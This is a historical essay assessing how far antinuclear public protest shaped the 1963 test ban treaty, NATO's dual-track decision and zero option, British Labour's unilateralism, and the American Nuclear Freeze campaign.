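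Concern about China better explains why the treaty came in 1963. American officials expected China to test a bomb soon, and Kennedy hoped a treaty would isolate it or at least make testing more damaging to it. By then the alliance between China and the Soviet Union was breaking down. In July 1963 a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow, quarrelling bitterly with its hosts, while the American envoy Averell Harriman was there negotiating the test ban. The British ambassador in Washington had predicted that the treaty would depend on how the Soviet talks with the Chinese went. The wife of the Soviet foreign minister told the American ambassador that the ban would be a way to call Beijing "to account" when it held its first test. Even so, Khrushchev ignored Harriman's hints about joint action against the Chinese programme, and told him that China would be "more restrained" once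 it had the bomb.

Officials themselves expected only modest strategic benefits from a test ban. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Kennedy in February 1963 that even a complete ban would not be enough to stop other countries from building weapons. The arms control agency largely agreed. Some of Kennedy's advisers pointed out that a country could develop a bomb with underground tests alone, and thought a partial ban was merely "worth a try".

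The United States' lead in weapons made the treaty safe for it to sign. McNamara reported in 1962 that a halt to testing would slow both sides equally while the United States was ahead, and that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let it continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. In the Senate debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator said that every witness but one believed the country had nuclear superiority. The lead helps explain why the United States agreed to the treaty, but not when, because Bethe's panel had made the same assessment in 1958. It also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union signed while it was behind.

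Harriman's explanation of Khrushchev's motives combines the two accounts. He thought Khrushchev wanted to use the ban to show up China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". Ten years of alarm about fallout had made the subject emotional. Without that alarm, a treaty that stopped neither weapons development nor the spread of the bomb would have been of little use for embarrassing the Chinese. Khrushchev also told Harriman that a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water met the demands of world opinion. When the Americans wanted a clause allowing nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, he objected that world opinion would not understand it, and the negotiators dropped it. The change to the text was small, but Khrushchev gave public opinion as the reason for it at the time.

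### Polls and the Senate

American polls from the summer of 1963 show solid support for the treaty, but they do not allow a clean comparison of opinion before and after it.

| Date | Question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July, before signing (Harris) | An agreement with the Soviet Union to ban tests | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| August, after signing (Gallup) | Should the Senate approve the treaty? | 61% | 18% | 21% |
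| October 1966 (Harris) | Was signing the treaty a good idea? | 75% | 8% | 17% |

The drop from 73 to 61 per cent probably does not mean that people turned against the treaty, because opposition hardly changed. The two firms asked different questions, and twice as many people told Gallup they had no opinion.

Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found that 47 per cent approved of a ban unconditionally and 26 per cent only with conditions such as inspections or proof that the Soviet Union would keep its word. Only 10 per cent of the whole sample gave less fallout as their reason, and 11 per cent wanted to end the risk of atomic war. Fallout may have started the public argument, but by 1963 Americans supported a ban for several reasons. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the poll, so someone in Kennedy's party thought it useful.

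Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions on arms control. He concluded that support of 60 to 69 per cent can move policy even against powerful officials, and that 70 to 79 per cent also deters opponents from attacking it. The 1963 test ban fits his rule, but a mutual halt to testing already had 64 per cent support in 1957, so the level of support cannot explain why the treaty came when it did. Graham calls the treaty only a "partial success".

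Ratification needed 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, with Cousins directing much of its work, and lobbied doubtful Republicans himself. Yet NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported on 29 July, a week before the signing, that officials already expected at least 80 votes. Officials had reason to sound confident, and Bell's *Survey Shows 73 Senators Favor Treaty* (1963) counted fewer supporters on 11 September, though still enough for ratification. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, reports that senators also defeated every proposed reservation. The summer campaign probably protected an existing majority, which earlier years of protest had done more to create.

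Kennedy most feared opposition from the Joint Chiefs, whose testimony could have defeated the treaty. He won their support by promising an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The public could help get the treaty through the Senate, but it had no say over these terms, which ensured that weapons development would continue.

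### What the treaty changed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone. Fallout continued after the three countries moved their tests underground. France went on to hold 50 atmospheric tests in the Pacific, and China held 23, the last in 1980. The treaty allowed underground tests only if the debris stayed inside the testing country, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes, but the National Security Archive (2013) describes American and Soviet explosions that leaked radioactivity across borders. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest programmes, had stopped the atmospheric tests that people feared most.

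The United States and the Soviet Union tested more often after the 1963 ban, even though underground tests cost more. On the usual tallies, the United States carried out about 300 tests up to the end of 1962 and about 730 from 1963 until it stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 up to 1962 and about 490 afterwards, the last in 1990. The American average rose from about 17 tests a year to 24, and the Soviet average from about 16 to 18.

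The antinuclear public clearly won governments' attention and put testing on their agenda, and in 1958 it helped to bring about an actual halt in testing. It also contributed to the 1963 treaty, though less than Wittner claims. The quarrel with China and the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis explain Khrushchev's change of mind better than any change in protest does. Public concern gave political value to a treaty that had limited strategic value. Without the protests, the superpowers might still have reached some understanding about the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, as they later did, but they would have had much less reason to begin by ending atmospheric tests. Public pressure changed where governments tested weapons but hardly affected which weapons they built.

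### Why the protests faded

The Joint Chiefs had worried that the treaty would bring "euphoria in the world" and weaken the West's vigilance against the Soviet Union, but the euphoria did more damage to the peace movement. Over the next few years the disarmament organisations shrank and nuclear weapons dropped out of public discussion, as Meyer's theory would predict. In this case, though, governments had dealt with part of the problem. Parents who had sent in their children's teeth to be tested had less cause to worry about fallout in milk, and the underground tests in Nevada produced no visible clouds.

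After the 1963 treaty, campaigners who wanted to end all testing had a harder goal and fewer supporters, and they could no longer rely on fear of fallout, the argument that had reached the most people. Campaigns for a complete ban revived only much later. Meanwhile, the American government honored its promises to the Joint Chiefs after public interest faded. Until 1993 it kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

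## The Euromissile protests and the zero option, 1977–1983

After the test ban, few people in Western Europe marched against nuclear weapons for more than a decade. Nehring and Ziemann (2011), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, trace the revival in West Germany to the mid-1970s, when Protestant groups and opponents of nuclear power stations took up the issue. The protesters found their first big cause in the summer of 1977 in the neutron bomb, which the United States had not yet put into production.

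### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 the *Washington Post* revealed American plans for neutron warheads, small hydrogen bombs that release more of their energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. American planners thought their existing battlefield warheads were so destructive that the Soviet Union would not believe NATO would fire them in West Germany. Neutron warheads could kill the crews of Soviet tanks, which outnumbered NATO's, while doing less damage to nearby towns. Opponents replied that a weapon that was easier to use would make leaders more likely to start a nuclear war. Soviet propaganda described the neutron warhead as a capitalist weapon that killed people and spared property.

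Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat and an architect of West Germany's détente with the East, attacked the weapon in his party's newspaper that July. He argued that morality came before solidarity with allies. The article helped set off protests and embarrassed Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, a fellow Social Democrat. In the Netherlands, more than a million people signed a petition that the Dutch Communists had started.

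President Jimmy Carter had to decide whether to produce the weapon, and Schmidt had to decide whether to accept it on West German soil. Each wanted the other to take the blame. *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* (Cary 2019) describes how Carter, who had moral doubts, tried to make production depend on a promise from the allies to deploy. Schmidt had doubts too, but he feared that Moscow would learn it could paralyse NATO by working on Western opinion. Officials eventually designed a compromise in which the allies would commit to deployment and NATO would offer to give up the weapon if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missiles. In the spring of 1978, with agreement close, Carter shocked his cabinet by refusing to go ahead, and in April he announced that he was deferring production.

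The protests explain why neither Carter nor Schmidt wanted to take responsibility for the decision on the neutron bomb, but they explain Carter's refusal less well. The allies had nearly agreed when he backed out, and by then his conscience seems to have mattered more than the petitions. Schmidt complained that he had risked his friendships in the party for nothing, but his government may have been less committed than this suggests. According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, it quietly worked to postpone the weapon indefinitely while appearing to accept it in principle. If so, the protests gave both governments a reason to avoid a weapon that neither much wanted. In 1981 Reagan ordered production but kept the warheads in the United States, so the campaign had helped to keep the weapon out of Europe without preventing its manufacture.

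### Why NATO offered talks along with missiles

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976 or 1977. The missile could carry three warheads about 5,000 km, far enough to reach any Western European capital but not most of the United States. Its mobile launcher made it hard to destroy. By October 1983 the Soviet Union had about 250 of them aimed at Western Europe and 175 at Asia. The United States had removed its last comparable missiles from Europe in the 1960s.

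NATO's strategy of flexible response was to meet an attack at whatever level was necessary and threaten to escalate in steps up to American long-range missiles. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had about as many long-range weapons as the United States, so Europeans doubted that a president would sacrifice an American city to save a German one. When a West German official asked the Pentagon in 1976 to compare the two sides' weapons in Europe separately, the State Department thought the request unhelpful because it implied that the American guarantee might fail.

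Schmidt made the problem public in a speech in London on 28 October 1977. He argued that equality in long-range weapons made the Soviet advantage in Europe more dangerous, and that the West had to deal with imbalances there too. Nehring and Ziemann think he was not asking for new missiles and mainly feared that the superpowers would make a deal at Europe's expense. In private he was less averse to missiles. In May 1979 he told the visiting American senator Joe Biden that "in the end it will be necessary to acquire some hardware".

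NATO had reasons besides the SS-20 for wanting new missiles. The United States was already developing the Pershing II and the cruise missile under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and some planners wanted them to fill a gap between battlefield weapons and long-range ones. In September 1979 a NATO group told ministers that the need for new missiles "stands on its own, independent from arms control". On that reasoning, NATO should have kept some of the missiles even if the Soviet Union scrapped every SS-20.

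European governments could not defend that position at home. Schmidt faced a Christian Democratic opposition that put rearmament first, while in his own Social Democratic Party, Bahr and the parliamentary leader, Herbert Wehner, wanted negotiation first. West Germans also did not want to lose the trade and family visits that détente had brought. The neutron bomb dispute had shown the political risk of proposing a weapon without also offering to negotiate. Schmidt insisted that West Germany must not be the only country on the continent to take the missiles, so the alliance also needed consent from smaller countries where opposition was strong.

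In June 1979 he tried to settle the matter directly with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and premier, Alexei Kosygin. He suggested that NATO would forgo its missiles if the SS-20s carried fewer warheads in total than the older missiles they replaced, but Moscow never answered.

In the dual-track decision of 12 December 1979, NATO ministers announced that they would deploy the new missiles from 1983 and offered talks in the meantime. They also promised to reconsider how many missiles NATO needed "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations", which left open the possibility that it would need none. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* calls this a paradox, because the allies had decided that the missiles were necessary but lacked the political will to rule out trading them all away. The negotiating track is one of the clearest effects of the antinuclear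 public on NATO's policy. It came before the largest demonstrations, when governments were responding to the neutron bomb protests and to the opposition they expected next.

### The marches

The two-track decision gave opponents four years to campaign before the first missiles arrived. Officials in Washington helped them. In January 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's nominee for secretary of state, told senators that there were "more important things" than living in peace. When he came to West Berlin, the local Greens called a demonstration under the motto that nothing was more important than peace.

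Cary gives crowd figures for all five countries that had agreed to consider hosting the missiles. Small countries with large crowds stand out more when we divide the figures by population.

| Country | Largest rally, October–November 1981 | People at the rally per 1,000 inhabitants | First missiles arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 250,000–300,000 (Bonn) | 4–5 | November 1983 |
| Britain | About 250,000 (London) | 4 | November 1983 |
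| Italy | 200,000 (Rome) | 4 | November 1983 |
| Belgium | 200,000 (Brussels) | 20 | March 1985 |
| Netherlands | Up to 400,000 (Amsterdam) | 28 | Never |

The higher figure for Bonn comes from Nehring and Ziemann, who call the rally of 10 October 1981 the largest demonstration in German history up to then. Almost 700 groups supported it. The crowds were larger two years later, as the missiles were about to arrive. About half a million people marched in Rome, and the usual figure for The Hague is 550,000. In West Germany about a million joined the protests of October 1983, including some 200,000 who formed a human chain 108 km long between Neu-Ulm and Stuttgart. One researcher counted 9,237 protest events in West Germany in 1983, against about 2,800 a year in the mid-1970s.

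Polls showed stable majorities against deployment in all five countries. Yet in both 1980 and 1984, between 68 and 92 per cent of people in each country thought NATO membership essential. Governments therefore could not conclude from the polls that they would lose office if they deployed the missiles. Cary, who takes these figures from the historian Maria Guasconi, notes that she gives no data from surveys that asked whether people favoured the dual-track decision, with its offer of talks. Someone who opposed the missiles might still have accepted them if the talks failed.

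### Where the zero option came from

The idea of a zero option circulated in Bonn ministries and reached NATO and the Americans by September 1979, more than two years before Reagan proposed it. The West German and Dutch governments both asked NATO to state publicly that successful talks could make the new missiles unnecessary, hoping to calm antinuclear feeling at home. Schmidt approved a sentence saying that "theoretically, total elimination" of the Soviet missiles would remove the need for NATO's. Carter's officials refused to include it because they feared that people would come to expect zero and the missiles would then be impossible to deploy.

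Many German Social Democrats had agreed to threaten deployment so that the Soviet Union would negotiate, and they thought only a zero outcome, with no missiles deployed, could justify the dual-track decision. Some party members, including Bahr, doubted that the threat was wise at all. The main Dutch campaigning group, the Interchurch Peace Council, went further. It wanted to rid the world of nuclear weapons, starting with those in the Netherlands, whatever the Soviet Union did. A mutual zero was a compromise for the Dutch government, which was caught between these campaigners and its allies.

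In Washington, the zero option appealed most to officials who wanted the missiles. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a critic of earlier arms treaties, usually gets credit for promoting it inside the Pentagon. His superior, Caspar Weinberger, argued on 13 October 1981, three days after the Bonn rally, that if the Soviet Union rejected zero after the United States had given it "a good try", the Europeans would have no alternative to the missiles. According to Gassert and colleagues, some of the administration's more dovish members rejected the idea. They had reason to if they wanted an early agreement, which would have required terms the Soviet Union might accept.

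Reagan announced the zero option at the National Press Club in Washington on 18 November 1981, twelve days before talks were due to open in Geneva. The United States would cancel its Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. The text in the Reagan Library's *1987 Reagan* (1987) shows that he had the marchers in mind. He said that some young people questioned why the West needed nuclear weapons and that some even proposed unilateral disarmament. He said "their questions deserve to be answered," then argued that a "rash departure" from existing policy could endanger the peace.

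The White House kept using the offer in public, and each repetition made it harder to withdraw. A memorandum in the same collection lists five speeches on nuclear arms reductions given in the United States between February and May 1982, including ones in Oklahoma City and at Reagan's old college in Illinois. Reagan repeated the offer in Bonn and Berlin that June, when he was trying to reassure the countries that would receive the missiles.

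### Did Washington want Moscow to refuse?

Critics thought the proposal was a trick because it asked the Soviet Union to destroy hundreds of missiles while the United States gave up missiles it had not yet deployed. The argument Weinberger made in private before the decision supports them. He had no reason to impress the public, and he valued the offer largely for the effect it would have in Europe if it failed. Cortright's report that American officials expected the Soviets to refuse also supports the critics.

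The charge fits Reagan less well than it fits the Pentagon. Beth Fischer, a contributor to the volume by Gassert and colleagues, considers him an abolitionist, as Freeman does, and sees his arms build-up as a way to push the Soviet Union into large cuts. On her account, offering zero was consistent with his policy. Weinberger also described only what would follow if Moscow refused, which does not prove that he would have regretted an acceptance. Reagan and the Pentagon could have supported the same proposal for opposite reasons, Reagan because he wanted to eliminate the missiles and the Pentagon because it wanted to deploy them.

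Protest seems to have shaped the proposal without changing what the Pentagon wanted from it. The offer was easy for voters to understand, gave many campaigners the number they asked for, and put the blame on Moscow if the missiles came. Without an antinuclear public in Europe, the United States would probably have proposed a ceiling on missiles, which NATO first had in mind when it spoke of "agreed limitations". But fear of the public did not dictate zero. Carter's officials had faced the same problem in 1979 and concluded that a public offer of zero would make deployment harder, while Weinberger concluded that it would make deployment easier.

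Meanwhile, in July 1982, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out an informal compromise known as the "walk in the woods". Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe, the United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would keep no more than 90 SS-20s in Asia. Kieninger reports that Moscow rejected it that September. The Pentagon disliked it too, because it gave up the Pershing II. On 30 March 1983 Reagan offered an interim agreement that would allow each side the same number of warheads worldwide, between 50 and 450, and kept zero as the final aim. Moscow rejected that as well.

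### The missiles arrive

The dispute over the missiles weakened Schmidt inside his own party, but the immediate cause of his coalition's fall in the autumn of 1982 was a quarrel over economic policy with his partners, the Free Democrats. They then helped make the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl chancellor. If the protests helped bring Schmidt down, they helped move the chancellorship from a party that was turning against the missiles to one that supported them. Kohl told Reagan that he would deploy them "even if I have to do it all by myself".

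West Germans voted in March 1983, close to the height of the protests. The parties that favoured deployment won about 56 per cent. The Social Democrats, now sceptical of the missiles, won 38 per cent, and the Greens won 6 per cent and entered the Bundestag for the first time. Cary notes that Britain, Italy and the Netherlands also elected governments that supported the missiles before deployment began. Nehring and Ziemann object that elections are snapshots of opinion and that voters rarely decide on one issue. They are right that the election was not a referendum on missiles, but it showed politicians worried about the marches that a West German government could support deployment and win.

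The Social Democrats formally turned against the missiles at a party congress in November 1983, with only 14 of some 400 delegates opposed to the change. The protesters had won over one of West Germany's two largest parties, but only after it had left office. On 22 November the Bundestag approved deployment by 286 votes to 226. The first missiles reached Britain, Italy and West Germany that month. Soviet negotiators left the Geneva talks on 23 November, as Moscow had decided months earlier. The large protests faded once the missiles had arrived.

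Belgium and the Netherlands, which had the largest crowds for their size, both delayed. Belgium did not take its first missiles until March 1985. The Dutch government accepted the dual-track decision in 1979 but postponed its own choice on hosting missiles. In 1984 it said it would host them only if the Soviet Union deployed more SS-20s by November 1985. The Soviet Union did, and the government agreed to take 48 cruise missiles, but the INF Treaty cancelled the deployment before any arrived.

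This fits Wittner's argument, which would lead us to expect delays where movements were stronger. Five countries are too few to settle the question, and the Netherlands and Belgium were also small allies that could delay without wrecking NATO's plan. West Germany could not, because its refusal would probably have ended the plan, and Kohl staked his government's credibility on going ahead. The protests may therefore have had the most effect in the countries whose decisions mattered least to the alliance. Even there they only postponed deployment, although in the Netherlands the delay was enough to keep the missiles out.

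### Did the protests encourage Moscow to wait?

A more serious charge against the protesters is that they delayed an agreement. If Soviet leaders expected public opinion to stop the missiles, they had no reason to scrap SS-20s in exchange for their cancellation. Reagan told NATO's secretary general in April 1983 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to negotiate seriously until the allies were ready to deploy. Kieninger also describes Soviet policy as a gamble on preventing deployment. According to Cary, the belief that the peace movement would block a Western response grew in Moscow until it became part of Soviet calculations. He thinks Carter's retreat on the neutron bomb had encouraged this hope.

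The historian Gerhard Wettig goes further, arguing from Soviet archives that Moscow directed much of the campaign through West German communists. He cites Soviet instructions to a group close to the West German Communist Party and suspects that an organiser of the Krefeld Appeal, a mass petition against the missiles, was in direct contact with Moscow.

Nehring and Ziemann accept Wettig's findings about what Soviet officials tried to do but dispute his conclusion about what they achieved. Only a minority of the groups behind the 1981 Bonn rally had links to the Communist Party. Activists argued openly about how much influence communists should have, and many who worked with them did so knowingly because they wanted to escape Cold War thinking. A movement under Moscow's control would hardly have unfurled banners in East Berlin calling for disarmament in East and West, as the Green politician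 Petra Kelly and some of her colleagues did in May 1983 before the police sent them back. Nehring and Ziemann also point out that the Soviets and East Germans had tried to influence West German politics since the country was founded, so these attempts cannot explain why so many people joined the movement in the 1980s.

Their reply answers the charge of control better than the charge of delay. Soviet leaders could bet on a movement to sway Western governments whether or not they directed it, and independent protesters would have looked more likely to succeed than communist ones. There is good evidence that Moscow did make this bet, which supports the charge of delay.

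But the bet does not show that an agreement would otherwise have come in 1982 or 1983. Gromyko had ignored Schmidt's offer in June 1979, before NATO announced its plan and the mass marches began. If hope in the protesters had been the main obstacle, Soviet leaders should have become more flexible once the missiles arrived and that hope failed. Instead they stayed away from talks until 1985 and did not agree to zero until 1987, under a new leader. Two Soviet leaders died in the meantime, which made any large concession harder.

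The protests may have delayed serious bargaining by up to four years, though one or two is more likely. An earlier deal would probably have removed fewer missiles, because every compromise on the table in 1982 and 1983 left SS-20s in Europe. Anyone who blames the protesters for the delay should therefore weigh the added danger of those years, including the Soviet war scare of 1983, against the larger reduction that followed.

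Philipp Gassert, one of the editors of the INF volume, argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that the movement failed to stop deployment in 1983 but moved West German opinion towards its aims. In August 1987 Kohl agreed to give up West Germany's 72 old Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. His government had insisted until then that they were not part of the superpower talks, and their fate had become an obstacle to the treaty. Kohl had just lost ground in state elections, his Free Democrat partners favoured giving the missiles up, and activists were planning new blockades for the autumn. Gassert thinks the prospect of another season of protest like that of 1983 made Kohl and his party reconsider.

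He acknowledges how hard it is to measure how protest affects decisions. West German opinion changed mostly after 1985, when the movement was shrinking and Gorbachev was offering disarmament. In September 1983, 53 per cent of West Germans polled felt anxious about threats from the East, while four years later 63 per cent saw no such threat. Gorbachev explains that change better than the marches do. Kohl also wanted the East German leader, Erich Honecker, to visit, which Moscow would not have allowed if Kohl had kept the missiles. The memory of the protests probably made it easier for Kohl to give way, but he had several other reasons to do so.

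## Mass campaigns that failed, and smaller ones that succeeded

The marchers of 1983 could not stop the missiles from arriving, though the missiles were later scrapped. Other mass campaigns never got what they asked for, and a history that omits them will overstate the effect of protest. The largest campaigns often won less than people who simply did not want a missile base or a test site near their homes. We would expect the opposite if, as Wittner concludes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan*, nuclear arms control "resulted primarily from the efforts of a worldwide citizens' campaign".

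### Labour and the British bomb

CND, founded in 1958, saw the Labour Party, then in opposition, as its best hope of unilateral disarmament. Trade unions cast most of the votes at Labour's annual conference, and each union's leaders cast its votes as a block, so winning over one large union could do more for CND than a march. Frank Cousins, who led the biggest union, the Transport and General Workers, was a convinced unilateralist. In October 1960 the conference passed two unilateralist resolutions, one by only 43,000 votes out of 6.5 million. Hugh Gaitskell, the party leader, told delegates that he and others would "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the decision.

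Most Labour MPs sided with Gaitskell and did not regard the conference vote as binding. His supporters spent the next year organising in local parties and union branches. Several unions, including the engineers, changed sides, and in October 1961 the conference rejected unilateralism by more than two to one. Block voting had exaggerated first CND's strength and then its defeat. When Labour came to power in 1964, it kept the Polaris missile submarines that the Conservatives had ordered.

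CND had a second chance in the 1980s. Its membership rose from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985, according to *Calling to Halt*, Bradford Martin's chapter on the Freeze. Michael Foot, who became Labour's leader in 1980, had taken part in the Aldermaston marches. The party's 1983 manifesto promised to cancel Trident, the planned successor to Polaris, to refuse the American cruise missiles and to adopt a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament. In the election that June, Labour won 27.6 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918.

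Defence was only one reason Labour lost in 1983. Britain had won the Falklands War the year before, and a group of senior Labour politicians had left to form a new party. This split the opposition vote, and the Conservatives won with a slightly smaller share than in 1979. But unilateral disarmament did not help Labour. Polls usually found that most people disliked cruise missiles, while only about a quarter wanted Britain to disarm alone. Labour had adopted CND's unpopular demand along with its popular one, and the party's leading figures disagreed publicly about unilateralism. James Callaghan, the previous Labour prime minister, attacked it during the campaign. The party lost again on a similar policy in 1987 and dropped it in 1989. CND had won Labour over twice in thirty years without changing the British arsenal.

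### The Nuclear Freeze

The American Freeze avoided CND's main weakness by asking both superpowers to stop together. Randall Forsberg, who wrote its founding document, began her career as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to *Calling to Halt*, she learned there that the talks on a complete test ban had failed because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. "Why not compromise on five?" she wondered. The two sides had disagreed about more than the number of inspections, but she continued to believe that ordinary people could judge such questions as well as experts.

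Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, a four-page paper of April 1980, proposed that the halt cover new missiles and aircraft as well as the weapons they would carry. Reductions would come later. Older peace groups had similar ideas, but one wanted the United States to freeze first and another wanted to halt nuclear power as well. Forsberg left both demands out. Santese (2023) explains in *The SDI* that she thought no disarmament campaign could succeed without the support of middle-class, middle-of-the-road voters.

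The first test came that November in western Massachusetts, where the activist Randall Kehler had collected enough signatures to put a mutual freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts. It passed by about three to two. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it carried 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan won on the same day. This was encouraging because it showed that Reagan's voters would support a freeze, but it also showed that they could do so and still vote for him.

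Later polls found the same mixture, and the campaign's leaders described their support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". In one poll, 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but opinion roughly reversed when respondents were told that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Claudia Kemper, in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, reports that more than 80 per cent of Americans wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, that about as many distrusted the Soviet Union, and that 82 per cent opposed disarming alone.

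The freeze campaign had wide support. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns passed freeze resolutions at their annual meetings. The Central Park rally followed in June. The usual estimate of the crowd is one million, but *Calling to Halt* estimates about 750,000. In that autumn's referendums, about 11.6 million people voted for a freeze and 7.9 million against, by the campaign's own count.

In California, the businessman Harold Willens, who helped pay for the campaign, insisted on wording that made clear the United States would check Soviet compliance. He also removed a clause about moving money from weapons to social needs, because polls suggested that it would lose the measure nearly 10 per cent of the vote. The measure passed by 52 to 48 per cent, so keeping the clause would probably have defeated it. But the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist complained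 to the journalist Paul Loeb that it had built no network able to produce a hundred letters to a congressman at short notice.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1982 | House of Representatives, freeze resolution | Rejected, 204–202 |
| Autumn 1982 | Referendums in ten states | Passed in all but Arizona |
| May 1983 | House, amended freeze resolution | Passed, 278–149 |
| May 1983 | House and Senate, money for the MX missile | Approved |
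| Autumn 1983 | Senate, freeze resolution | Rejected |
| November 1984 | Presidential election | Reagan 59%, Walter Mondale 41% |

The freeze resolution that the House passed in May 1983 was not binding, and it left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze their weapons. It covered only weapons whose limits both sides could verify, and either side could abandon the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Members could therefore vote for it to please campaigners and, a few weeks later, vote for the MX. Maar concludes that their loyalty to the freeze was mostly rhetorical. Some probably saw no contradiction, since the administration was telling them that the MX would help it bargain for reductions.

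Mondale and his party's platform supported the freeze, and he lost 49 states. But the election was a poor test of the idea because he never made arms control a central issue. The economy was also recovering, and Reagan had begun to speak more gently about the Soviet Union, which gave voters who feared nuclear war a less clear reason to choose Mondale.

### The White House organises

The Reagan administration took little notice of American campaigners until early 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution. William Clark, the national security adviser, then set up the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, which brought together officials from several departments. According to Santese, the group aimed to keep anxious Americans from becoming activists by persuading them that the president's policies would do more than a freeze to prevent nuclear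 war.

The officials disagreed about how to do this. Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, warned in April that it would be very hard to neutralise the movement completely, and advised against mocking people whose views might rest on moral conviction. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze" for its own proposals. Congressional allies tried something similar with a resolution, which campaigners called the "phony freeze", for a freeze that would begin only after large reductions.

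The group's first recommendations led to Reagan's speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982, in which he set out his START proposal. He had said the month before that a nuclear war could not be won. Santese argues that public pressure made him announce the proposal before he had finished the build-up he wanted to bargain from. The early announcement is the clearest effect of the Freeze on policy, and it fits Haig's wish to slow the peace movement, but the pressure changed the date of the offer more than its terms.

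Other officials tried to divide the movement's supporters. The Catholic bishops were drafting a pastoral letter condemning the arms race, and Republicans lost 7 per cent of the Catholic vote in the 1982 elections. An anonymous memorandum that December recommended changing the subject to abortion, on which the bishops agreed with Reagan. Cavaney expected almost all evangelical Protestants to oppose the freeze, but a poll found them in favour by three to one (Peterson 2011, *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*). Reagan also claimed that foreign agents had helped organise the big demonstrations. In March 1983 newspapers reported that the FBI had concluded that the Soviet Union did not directly control or manipulate the movement.

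The White House had little success with the public, which passed nearly every referendum the administration opposed. Its efforts may have worked in Congress, where it lobbied heavily and two votes decided the result in August 1982.

### Was missile defence an answer to the Freeze?

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the new freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Some of his allies had already recommended missile defence as a way to counter the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. A writer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, predicted that it would turn the movement "inside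 out".

Santese, like the journalist Frances FitzGerald, sees the speech largely as a response to domestic politics. Congress had refused money for the MX missile at the end of 1982 and would vote on it again in May, and Reagan's popularity was falling. The speech borrowed the movement's language about freeing the world from nuclear war, only two weeks after Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire.

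But the announcement surprised even Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, which would be odd if it had come out of the administration's joint effort against the Freeze. Teller had been arguing for missile defences long before the Freeze began, and his letter is evidence of how he tried to persuade Reagan, not of why Reagan agreed. Reagan also refused to bargain the programme away in his second term, when the Freeze had faded and he no longer needed to counter it. The movement probably influenced the timing and wording of the speech, and had much less to do with Reagan's wish for a shield.

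The speech hurt the campaign, whatever Reagan's motive. SDI was a research project, with no missile or building site to protest against, and the Freeze organised no major event about it. Reagan could now say that he too wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and that he had a plan. After September 1984, Gallup stopped asking Americans about the freeze and asked about SDI instead.

Peterson, by contrast, thinks the White House treated the Freeze as a threat to Reagan's voters and budget, and never as a reason to reconsider its arms policy. On the day of the Central Park rally, the largest protest in American history, Reagan wrote in his diary about a bad film he had watched and not about the rally, Peterson points out. The diary is thin evidence that the Freeze hardly troubled Reagan, since Freeman found that he discussed the campaigner Helen Caldicott with his advisers. But Peterson's broader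 point fits the memoranda, in which officials worry about Catholics, swing voters and the evening news, and seldom consider whether a freeze might be a good idea.

### The complete test ban

Ending underground tests took campaigners far longer than winning the 1963 treaty. In 1974 the superpowers agreed not to conduct underground tests above 150 kilotons, a limit so high that it barely hindered weapons designers. President Carter opened talks on a complete ban in 1977, but they stalled, and Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume them.

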